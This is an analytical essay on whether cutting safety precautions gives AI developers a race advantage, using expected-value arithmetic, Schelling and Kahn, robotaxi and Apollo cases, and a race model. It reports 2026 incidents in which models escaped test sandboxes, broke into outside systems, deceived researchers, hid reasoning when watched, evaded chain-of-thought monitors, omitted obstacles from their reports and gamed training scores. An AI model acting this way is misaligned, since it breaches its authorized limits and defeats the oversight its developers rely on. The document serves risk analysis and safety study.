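# Whether accepting more risk gives a party a credible advantage in an AI development race

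## What it means to accept more risk in an AI race

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The direct competitors are frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, in China. Their governments write the safety rules, decide whether advanced chips may cross borders and, in a crisis, would decide whether to attack a rival's data centers. Whether the two states are racing is in dispute. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but they add that talk of a race could push China into one.

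Every developer has to choose how much time to spend on precautions that make a disaster less likely once a system exists. Before release, staff or outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities. Developers can also contain the model by limiting what it can reach, such as by running it on computers without an open internet connection. They can monitor what it does in use, partly by reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning. They can also delay a finished model's release or pause training. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking.

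### Three claims in one

The usual argument against such pauses is that if one side slows down for safety, the other side will win. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes this as a common intuition about the United States and China, and argues against it. Leavy (2026) puts the intuition bluntly in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, reports the underlying worry that an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history.

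Companies make the same argument about each other. A developer that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI wrote a version of this argument into its safety framework in 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

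The argument for racing can be stated as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument this way in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). They reject it because they think it overstates the benefits of winning and leaves out how much one side's racing makes the other side race.

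The slogan actually contains three separate claims:

- A party that takes more risk develops AI faster than it would have done with full precautions.
- That party finishes first.
- Its rival believes this, and makes concessions to avoid it.

A developer can gain speed by accepting more risk and still be far from finishing first. For example, a developer that is eight months behind and saves three months by skipping tests is still five months behind. The leader may also respond by skipping tests of its own. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this leads every company to invest less in safety than it would like, and so accept more risk, while their relative positions stay about the same.

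Speed is also ambiguous. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, from longer waits before public release. Limits on inputs slow the growth of capability, while a longer wait only delays access for customers and for competitors who learn from the released model, and the developer can keep building in the meantime. So a company that releases early isn't necessarily building faster.

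The claim about concessions also requires the rival to change its behavior, for example by slowing its own program, sharing technology or signing an agreement on worse terms than it wanted. But a rival that is fully convinced it is about to lose can instead speed up or attack, so convincing it is not enough to win concessions.

All three claims also leave out whether the winner's system works safely. Finishing first with a system that causes a disaster is no advantage. In an invented example, a cautious party has a 50 percent chance of finishing first and a safety level of 90 percent, meaning that its system, once built, has a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. Its chance of finishing first with a safe system is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. If it cuts precautions, and its chance of finishing first rises to 70 percent while its safety level falls to 60 percent, its chance of finishing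 first with a safe system drops to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The chance that it finishes first and its system causes a disaster rises from 5 percent to 28 percent. With other numbers, cutting precautions would leave the party better off, and the claim that risk-takers win the race is not enough to determine which numbers apply.

### Four things that look like risk tolerance

Risk tolerance here means how large a chance of disaster or serious setback a party will accept for a better chance of winning. Outsiders can't observe it directly, because they see only what the party does. If a developer cancels a month of testing, for example, at least four different states of mind could explain the decision.

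The developer's leaders may like to gamble. They know the odds and take a bet that most people would refuse. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, wrote in a passage of *Thinking About the Unthinkable* that the Hudson Institute reprints that many decision-makers in history were delighted to play "double or nothing" when the odds looked good.

Some experimental evidence suggests that taste for risk matters less than one might expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step along a track, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending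 on the group. A player with a 60 percent maximum who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

The researchers also measured each participant's taste for risk, but it did not significantly predict who chose Unsafe. Participants did not behave differently under the 60 and 90 percent caps either, which was the comparison registered in advance. Whether the opponent had just chosen Unsafe was a better predictor. That finding deserves less weight because it comes from an exploratory analysis, run after the planned tests found no effect, and a game among experimental subjects is very different from a government's decision. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who act recklessly are reckless by temperament.

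Another party might be strongly averse to risk but cancel the tests because it expects them to find little. Even with the same test results, one developer can put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, because current tests are often hard to interpret. In Rodriguez's account, Astra distinguished safety tests from real use about half the time, so its good behavior in a test was weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model after the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

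When many parties make such estimates, the most optimistic party tends to decide for everybody. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will make the mistake, even if none of them is fond of risk.

Fear of losing can have the same effect. A party may believe the danger is real and dislike it, but dread the rival's victory more. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat by the Soviet Union was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who reason this way about AI could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it.

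Some parties also accept a risk because others will bear the harm. A developer that releases a model skilled at hacking collects the subscription revenue, but if criminals use the model to break into hospitals, the hospitals pay for the damage. The developer may therefore face little risk itself.

A rival needs to know which of these it faces because each calls for a different response. Credible evidence of danger may stop a party that underestimates the danger, but it won't stop one that already accepts the odds. Threats seem particularly bad for dealing with a frightened party, since they confirm its fear. A promise about how the winner would treat the loser might work better. A developer that passes the harm on to others will care about liability, or about retaliation that makes it suffer the harm too. A real gambler will stop only if the odds get worse or the prize gets smaller.

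The rival also has to consider that the party may be faking its willingness to take risks. In the Hudson Institute's extracts from his book *On Escalation*, Kahn says a negotiator can gain from madness, or from a reputation for it, and calls this the "rationality of irrationality". A party that wants concessions therefore has a reason to appear willing to take large risks, whether or not it is.

### Who bears the danger

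The word "risk" also covers several different dangers, and they don't fall on the same people.

Commercial and legal damage falls mostly on the risk-taker. A company that releases a faulty model may lose customers, face lawsuits or lose permission to operate. These are private risks, and they can make it lose the time it hoped to save. The setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment was entirely private, since one player's Unsafe choices never endangered the other. That limits how far the results apply to the dangers that people worry about most in AI.

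Loss of control is the extreme case of a shared risk. If a system far more capable than people pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it, the harm reaches the developer, its cautious rivals and everyone outside the race. A smaller accident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, might damage only the developer's machines, or it might damage somebody else's.

War is also a shared risk, but it requires a decision or a blunder by governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes war more likely because it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They add that AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two governments could each believe they would win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they think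 either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

Whether a risk is private or shared affects both speed and bargaining. Private risk gives the party taking it a reason to slow down and gives its rival nothing to fear, so a company can't extract much from a competitor by threatening to bankrupt itself. Shared risk gives the risk-taker less reason to slow down, because others would bear part of the harm, and it is the only kind that could frighten a rival into giving way. When risk is shared, a cautious party's precautions protect it from its own system but not from its rival's.

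### Terms from nuclear strategy

Most of the vocabulary for this kind of pressure comes from the Cold War, when two governments had to bargain while each could destroy the other.

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from starting something by threatening to retaliate if it does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) contrasts this with a threat that compels, which aims to make an opponent act or stop acting. In his example, a driver parks across a road, and an oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. To make the parked driver move, the oncoming driver has to arrange things so that he will crash unless the road clears, which is much harder. "Slow your program or we will keep racing" is a threat of this second kind.

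A threat is credible if its target believes the threatener would carry it out, either because the threatener would want to when the time came or because it would have no way to back out. A threat to do something suicidal is therefore usually not credible. Threats also differ from warnings. A developer that would keep racing anyway, in its own interest, is giving a warning when it says so, and it has nothing to offer in return for a concession.

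A suicidal threat is hard to believe, so Schelling proposed threatening a *chance* of disaster instead. If a man in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip us both over", his companion doesn't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the companion has a reason to row, because the boat may now tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. The danger has to be real and partly outside the threatener's control, and it accumulates over time. Schelling imagines a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for every week the opponent holds out, which exposes both parties to a risk of about 23 percent over half a year.

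Schelling defines brinkmanship between states as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a person may fall despite his best efforts and drag down anyone roped to him. In an AI race, the shared danger could be loss of control over AI as well as war. How far down the slope a party will go depends on its critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than give way.

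Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict. In an AI race it might run from tighter chip controls through cyberattacks on a rival's laboratories to strikes on data centers. In *The Concept of Escalation*, Kahn (1970) observes that either side could often win with a modest increase in effort if the other side did not match it. Both hold back mainly because they fear the other will react, or overreact, so he called escalation a "competition in risk-taking". His escalation ladder had 44 rungs between a minor crisis and all-out war, and he insisted that nothing forced anyone to climb from one rung to the next.

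Escalation control is the ability to move up or down such a ladder without losing control of the conflict. Escalation dominance is a stronger position, in which a party is better placed than its rival at every higher level, so the rival has no reason to escalate. In a 1984 passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, Kahn's test for dominance was whether Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to continued conflict. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* warns that the idea is informal, with no agreed mathematical form or method of measurement. It gives the example of Vietnam, where the United States had far more military power than North Vietnam but lacked escalation dominance because North Vietnam could absorb each increase in pressure.

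## What skipping precautions gains and costs in development time

The time a developer saves by accepting more risk depends on which precaution it skips. Some precautions take computing power or staff away from building the next model, while others only keep a finished model from customers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work after models under test broke into real computer systems, and published accounts of what they had stopped. These accounts leave out a lot but allow rough estimates.

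### What each precaution costs

The delay from monitoring is easier to estimate than the delay from other precautions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's automated monitors add roughly 20 percent to the inference compute they cover. Inference is the computing a model does when it answers or acts. It makes up a large part of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the number of chips were fixed, 10 weeks of work consisting entirely of inference would take about 12 weeks with monitoring. The real delay should be smaller, because training also involves computing that needs no monitoring. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

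Containment takes engineering work and delays research. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation and less internet access for code that its models write, and it had to check each piece of research separately before restarting it. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting. OpenAI says the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give the total delay in weeks.

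Security work mostly takes staff time. In a company-wide effort to harden its defenses that began in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer stayed for two months, they spent a combined 25 years on the effort. Most of that time would probably have gone to new product features rather than the next model, although some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards.

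Anthropic also spent time on its training environments, which are the practice tasks for reinforcement learning and the software that scores them. A badly built environment gives high scores for cheating. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its scores. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and put them back only after fixing them. Skipping this work might not have saved time, because some of the flagged tasks were broken and a model presumably learns little from a broken task.

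The delay from pre-release testing is harder to isolate, because developers fix problems while they test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Between August 7 and September 3, it ran more tests, strengthened the model's safeguards and had people try to break them. This work delayed the release by at most 27 days, and by less if OpenAI had never planned to release the model immediately.

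A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue and users, but its researchers may be able to use the model to build its successor. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on inputs from longer waits before release, which implies that only some of the time a company spends on precautions delays its progress in capabilities. But OpenAI also made Astra pass a check of whether it behaved as intended before anyone used it inside the company. If researchers rely on a new model to write code and run experiments, a check like that slows research as well as sales.

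### Time saved against time lost

Suppose that the precautions a developer skips would have taken S months. With probability p, skipping them leads to a setback that costs L months. The developer then gains S months with probability 1 − p, and S − L months with probability p. On average it gains

(1 − p) × S + p × (S − L) = S − pL.

Skipping precautions saves time on average when the chance of a setback, p, is below S/L, where S is the time saved and L is the delay a setback causes. If doing so saves two months and a setback causes a four-month delay, the break-even chance is 2/4, or 50 percent. At a 30 percent chance of a setback, the average gain is 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8 months, or about three and a half weeks.

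That average of 0.8 months is a little misleading, because the developer finishes either two months early (70 percent of the time) or two months late (30 percent). A laggard that is one month behind, and would otherwise certainly lose, now wins 70 percent of the time. A laggard that is three months behind is still a month behind when everything goes well. So even with no setback, the gamble changes the winner only if the gap is under two months and the leader doesn't speed up in response.

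Developers also take this kind of gamble more than once. Over five rounds with the same numbers, the average gain is four months, but the chance of at least one setback is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. That is still a good bet if every setback causes a four-month delay, but a very bad one if a setback can end the program. S can never exceed the time that the precautions would have taken, while L has no upper limit. If L is 20 months instead of four, the break-even probability falls from 50 to 10 percent.

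The formula counts only effects on the developer's own schedule. If a model damages a hospital's computers and the developer carries on as before, L is zero, no matter how bad the damage was.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their isolated test environments, communicated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems from an outside evaluator's test environment.

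Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI did so again in September, after another research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes, by August 18 |
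| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still on hold on September 1 |
| OpenAI, as reported by The Tribune | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Yes, on October 1 |
| Anthropic | Hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Internal ones briefly, external ones for longer | Yes, by August 31 |
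| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly; some still on hold on August 31 |

The main pauses are therefore over, but some restrictions remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it restarted training.

L for OpenAI was half a month if the two-week halt is the right measure. If the largest run would otherwise have gone ahead from July 20, that run lost 39 days. Neither number measures how far OpenAI's capability was set back, because smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The chips meant for the halted runs could also be used for something else. The September pause was shorter but broader, because it also stopped OpenAI's staff from using the most capable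 models in their own work.

The money mattered far less than the lost time. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also cut off access to the research model that had caused most of the damage.

S is easier to estimate here than usual because one of the precautions OpenAI skipped was monitoring. OpenAI already had systems that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It believes the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The evaluations had restarted by about July 8, and OpenAI began to stop them on July 19. If monitoring had made those 11 days of work take 20 percent longer, it would have added about two days, assuming the rest of the company had to wait for the results.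 The break-even chance of a setback is then 2/14, or about 14 percent, if L is 14 days, and about 5 percent if L is 39 days.

The true chance is unknown, but a well-informed estimate in early July would very likely have been at least 5 percent. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen a model get onto the internet without permission.

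This calculation probably attributes too much of the two weeks to the incident. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and it also had Astra's hacking ability to worry about. Some of the two weeks also went into precautions that OpenAI would have needed eventually, so skipping them earlier had only postponed that work.

Shortcuts earlier in training may also raise p. Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. A developer that merely neglected its environments would expose its model to much less cheating than Anthropic did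 deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments that its checks missed contributed to its July incidents.

### Did pausing cost OpenAI its place?

Pausing its largest run does not appear to have put OpenAI behind its competitors. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after OpenAI restarted the run and scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to rank models by their results on many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On a second index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53.

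This is weak evidence that pausing doesn't delay development. OpenAI was already evaluating Astra in early August, so it must have done much of the work on it before the pause, and the large runs it held back were for future versions. Most of any delay should therefore come later.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October and that it was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, between 17 and 47 days after the cancelled model's planned release, depending on the day in October. The cancellation may have delayed capability by much less than it delayed release, because the replacement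 was a later version.

The decision to cancel was also partly about product quality. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A business that hands its accounts to an AI system wants both anyway. When a precaution also improves the product, a company that skips it gains less than the development time saved would suggest.

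It's less clear how much the wait improved safety. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of whether the model behaves as intended. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI may have avoided releasing something much worse, but GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than the model already on sale.

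By November OpenAI was no longer first. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Hong notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the same two models topped Epoch's index. Between OpenAI's lead and Anthropic's, Google held first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, until Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

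In these rankings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, and about three fewer than Fable 5.2. At that pace, OpenAI would need around six weeks to gain three points, though index points don't translate neatly into time and the true figure could easily be half or double that. A two-month saving could close a gap of about six weeks, so skipping precautions could plausibly change which of the leading American companies is in first place. But first place changed hands within weeks anyway, and it's hard to see what a company would gain from it that would justify much risk.

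The rankings can't show how far OpenAI's pauses set it back, because Anthropic paused too. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to start the investigation that uncovered its own incidents. One developer's accident can therefore slow its rivals, and in a race only the difference between their delays matters. If a setback delays the risk-taker by four months and scares its rival into a three-month delay, the risk-taker loses only one month relative to the rival. With S = 2 and p = 0.3, its average gain on the rival is 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 months, about twice as much as before.

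### A developer that would not have paused

The larger difficulty with using 2026 to estimate L is that OpenAI mostly chose its own delay. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as having informed the administration voluntarily of its plan to hold Astra back. A developer with greater risk tolerance could have had the same accident, closed the particular hole that its models had used and gone back to training within days. (Anthropic had dropped its own earlier commitment to pause in February.)

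If a setback delays such a developer by half a month instead of four months, then with S = 2 and p = 0.3 the gamble's average gain rises from 0.8 to 1.85 months. Because S is now larger than L, the gamble saves time even if a setback is certain, so the break-even rule no longer limits when the gamble is worthwhile. Risk tolerance therefore makes a developer more willing to skip precautions and also shortens its pause if something goes wrong.

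But p doesn't stay at 30 percent if nobody fixes the cause. OpenAI paused, isolated its systems and expanded its monitoring in August, but another model still reached the internet in September. The company then had teams of its own agents attack its defenses, and they found previously unknown flaws and escaped from their test environments. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several more weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reported in October. OpenAI told both organizations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

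A developer that skipped the pause would probably have gained a few weeks, but it would have been running more capable models behind defenses that had already failed once. That would have made a second accident more likely, possibly one serious enough for a government or court to impose a pause and set its length.

### Robotaxis: when a regulator sets the length of the setback

No race to advanced AI has finished, so self-driving taxis are a useful comparison. Several companies raced to build much the same product, some took more risk than others, and public authorities could take their cars off the road.

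On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test. The company stopped testing on all public roads and resumed nine months later on a much smaller scale. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

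Cruise, which General Motors controlled, came closer to succeeding. In August 2023 California let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

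Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

Waymo was far ahead before either accident, so its lead doesn't prove that caution wins. In early 2018 Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Waymo also had nearly a decade of work behind it and a very rich parent company, so Uber might well have lost even without the crash. Waymo has had safety problems too, including a software recall in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. The race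 isn't over either, since Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 and Chinese companies run large services.

The case is better evidence about L. Uber lost nine months of road testing, and Cruise lost its whole robotaxi program, although its car did not cause the first collision and much of the harm to the company came from how it dealt with the regulator afterward. Neither company could decide on its own when to end its pause, whereas AI developers mostly can, because they don't need anything like a driving permit to train models. Under the rules of 2026, an AI company that cuts corners should therefore expect a shorter setback than a robotaxi company would after a similarly serious accident.

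### The Moon race: setbacks on both sides, and a gamble that paid off

Both sides in the race to the Moon took large risks, and both had fatal accidents within three months of each other. On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, who were in a cabin full of pure oxygen with a hatch they could not open quickly. In April the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although earlier uncrewed flights of the spacecraft had gone badly. He died when the parachute failed during the descent.

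The United States launched its next crew in October 1968, more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. The Soviet Union launched its next crew the same month, 18 months after Komarov died on Soyuz 1. Either delay would be very long in AI development in 2026, but because both countries were delayed, their relative positions changed by only about two months. NASA kept testing its Moon rocket without a crew while it rebuilt the spacecraft, so the program as a whole lost less than 20 months.

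NASA then gambled successfully by sending Apollo 8 into lunar orbit without a lunar lander. When it made the decision in the summer of 1968, the lander was running late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, which had suffered engine failures and severe vibration on its previous flight in April. Without a lander, the astronauts also had no spare engine to bring them home if the main one failed. Apollo 8 left on December 21, orbited the Moon ten times and returned safely on December 27.

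The Soviet Union was more cautious at this point. It had flown tortoises around the Moon in September, but its next spacecraft lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return in November. Soviet leaders kept cosmonauts off the flights that followed and never sent anyone around the Moon.

Suppose that flying Apollo 8 without the lander saved NASA about two and a half months, since a crew first tested the lander in space in March 1969, and that losing the crew would have caused a delay of about 20 months, as the Apollo 1 fire did. The gamble would then save time on average only if the chance of losing the crew was below 12.5 percent. The crew's safe return doesn't show that it was, because even with a 40 percent chance of disaster, a crew would return safely 60 percent of the time. People who cite Apollo 8 as a successful gamble are selecting it for its outcome.

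Apollo 8 fits the point about gaps. The race to send people around the Moon was close enough that a few months could decide it, but the race to land there was much less close. The rocket that the Soviet Union needed for a landing failed in February 1969 and again on July 3, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. NASA could probably have waited for the lander to be ready and still landed first.

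The Moon race also had a finish line that everyone recognized, and the three astronauts on Apollo 8 had agreed to take the risk. If they had died, the Soviet program would have carried on and probably gained from it. If a developer loses control of a very capable AI system, its rival might not be able to gain anything.

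## Whether a cautious leader can match a rival that takes more risk

Skipping precautions saves time, but whether that changes who finishes first depends on how the rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that response mathematically, and other researchers have since extended the model.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

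For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.3. It beats a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.2. But the winner's system has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system is safe, and 0 if the winning system causes a disaster, whoever built it. If a rival wins with a safe system, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to that win.

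Enmity, e, also measures risk tolerance here. Suppose a team can either win for certain at a safety level of s or let a fully safe rival win. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth 1 − e, so it prefers to win whenever the chance of disaster, 1 − s, is below e. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30 percent chance of disaster to stop a fully safe rival from winning.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 5, the strongest team is often so far ahead that another team couldn't catch it even by dropping all precautions. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by lowering its safety level by a little over 0.1.

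Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In one version of the model, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

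Suppose every team has the same safety level s, and one team lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the team gains ε × es/μ. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

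s = μ/(en).

This is the equilibrium safety level whenever μ is below en. When μ is higher than that, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams and μ = e = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5. Each team wins half the time, and since losing is worth nothing, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one team drops to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5, it wins about 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238, because each win is more likely to end in disaster. The overall chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 56 percent.

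The equilibrium is very sensitive to the number of teams and the enmity between them. With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, both take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so no team is more risk-tolerant than another, and the most capable team always wins in equilibrium. A simple variation on their model gives the teams different enmities. If one of two teams has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5, with μ still at 1, the same method gives safety levels of about 0.68 for the risk-tolerant team and 0.78 for the cautious one, and the risk-tolerant team wins about 60 percent of the time.

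When nobody knows who is ahead, risk tolerance improves a team's odds, even against a rival that responds. The cautious team cuts its precautions only about two-thirds as much as its rival does. But if both teams had an enmity of 0.5, they would take full precautions, and each would have a 50 percent chance of finishing first with a safe system. When one team is more risk-tolerant, its chance falls to about 41 percent and the cautious team's falls to about 31 percent.

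### When everybody knows who is ahead

The result changes if all teams know each other's capabilities. Only the top two teams then matter, and the outcome depends on Δ, the capability gap between them.

Suppose the leader's safety level is s. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap, so its own safety level must be just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore prefers to undercut the leader if

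s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or es > Δ.

If the leader lowers its safety level to Δ/e, the laggard no longer gains from undercutting it. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If the enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The leader wins in both cases, so the laggard's greater tolerance for risk makes the race far more dangerous without improving the laggard's own position.

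The laggard's safety level in that second case is even lower, at about 0.05. This doesn't harm the laggard, because it never finishes its system, but it means that the leader would lose if it raised its own safety level above 0.25. The leader's enmity makes no difference here, because even a leader that didn't mind losing would rather build a system with a 25 percent chance of being safe than let a rival build one with a 5 percent chance.

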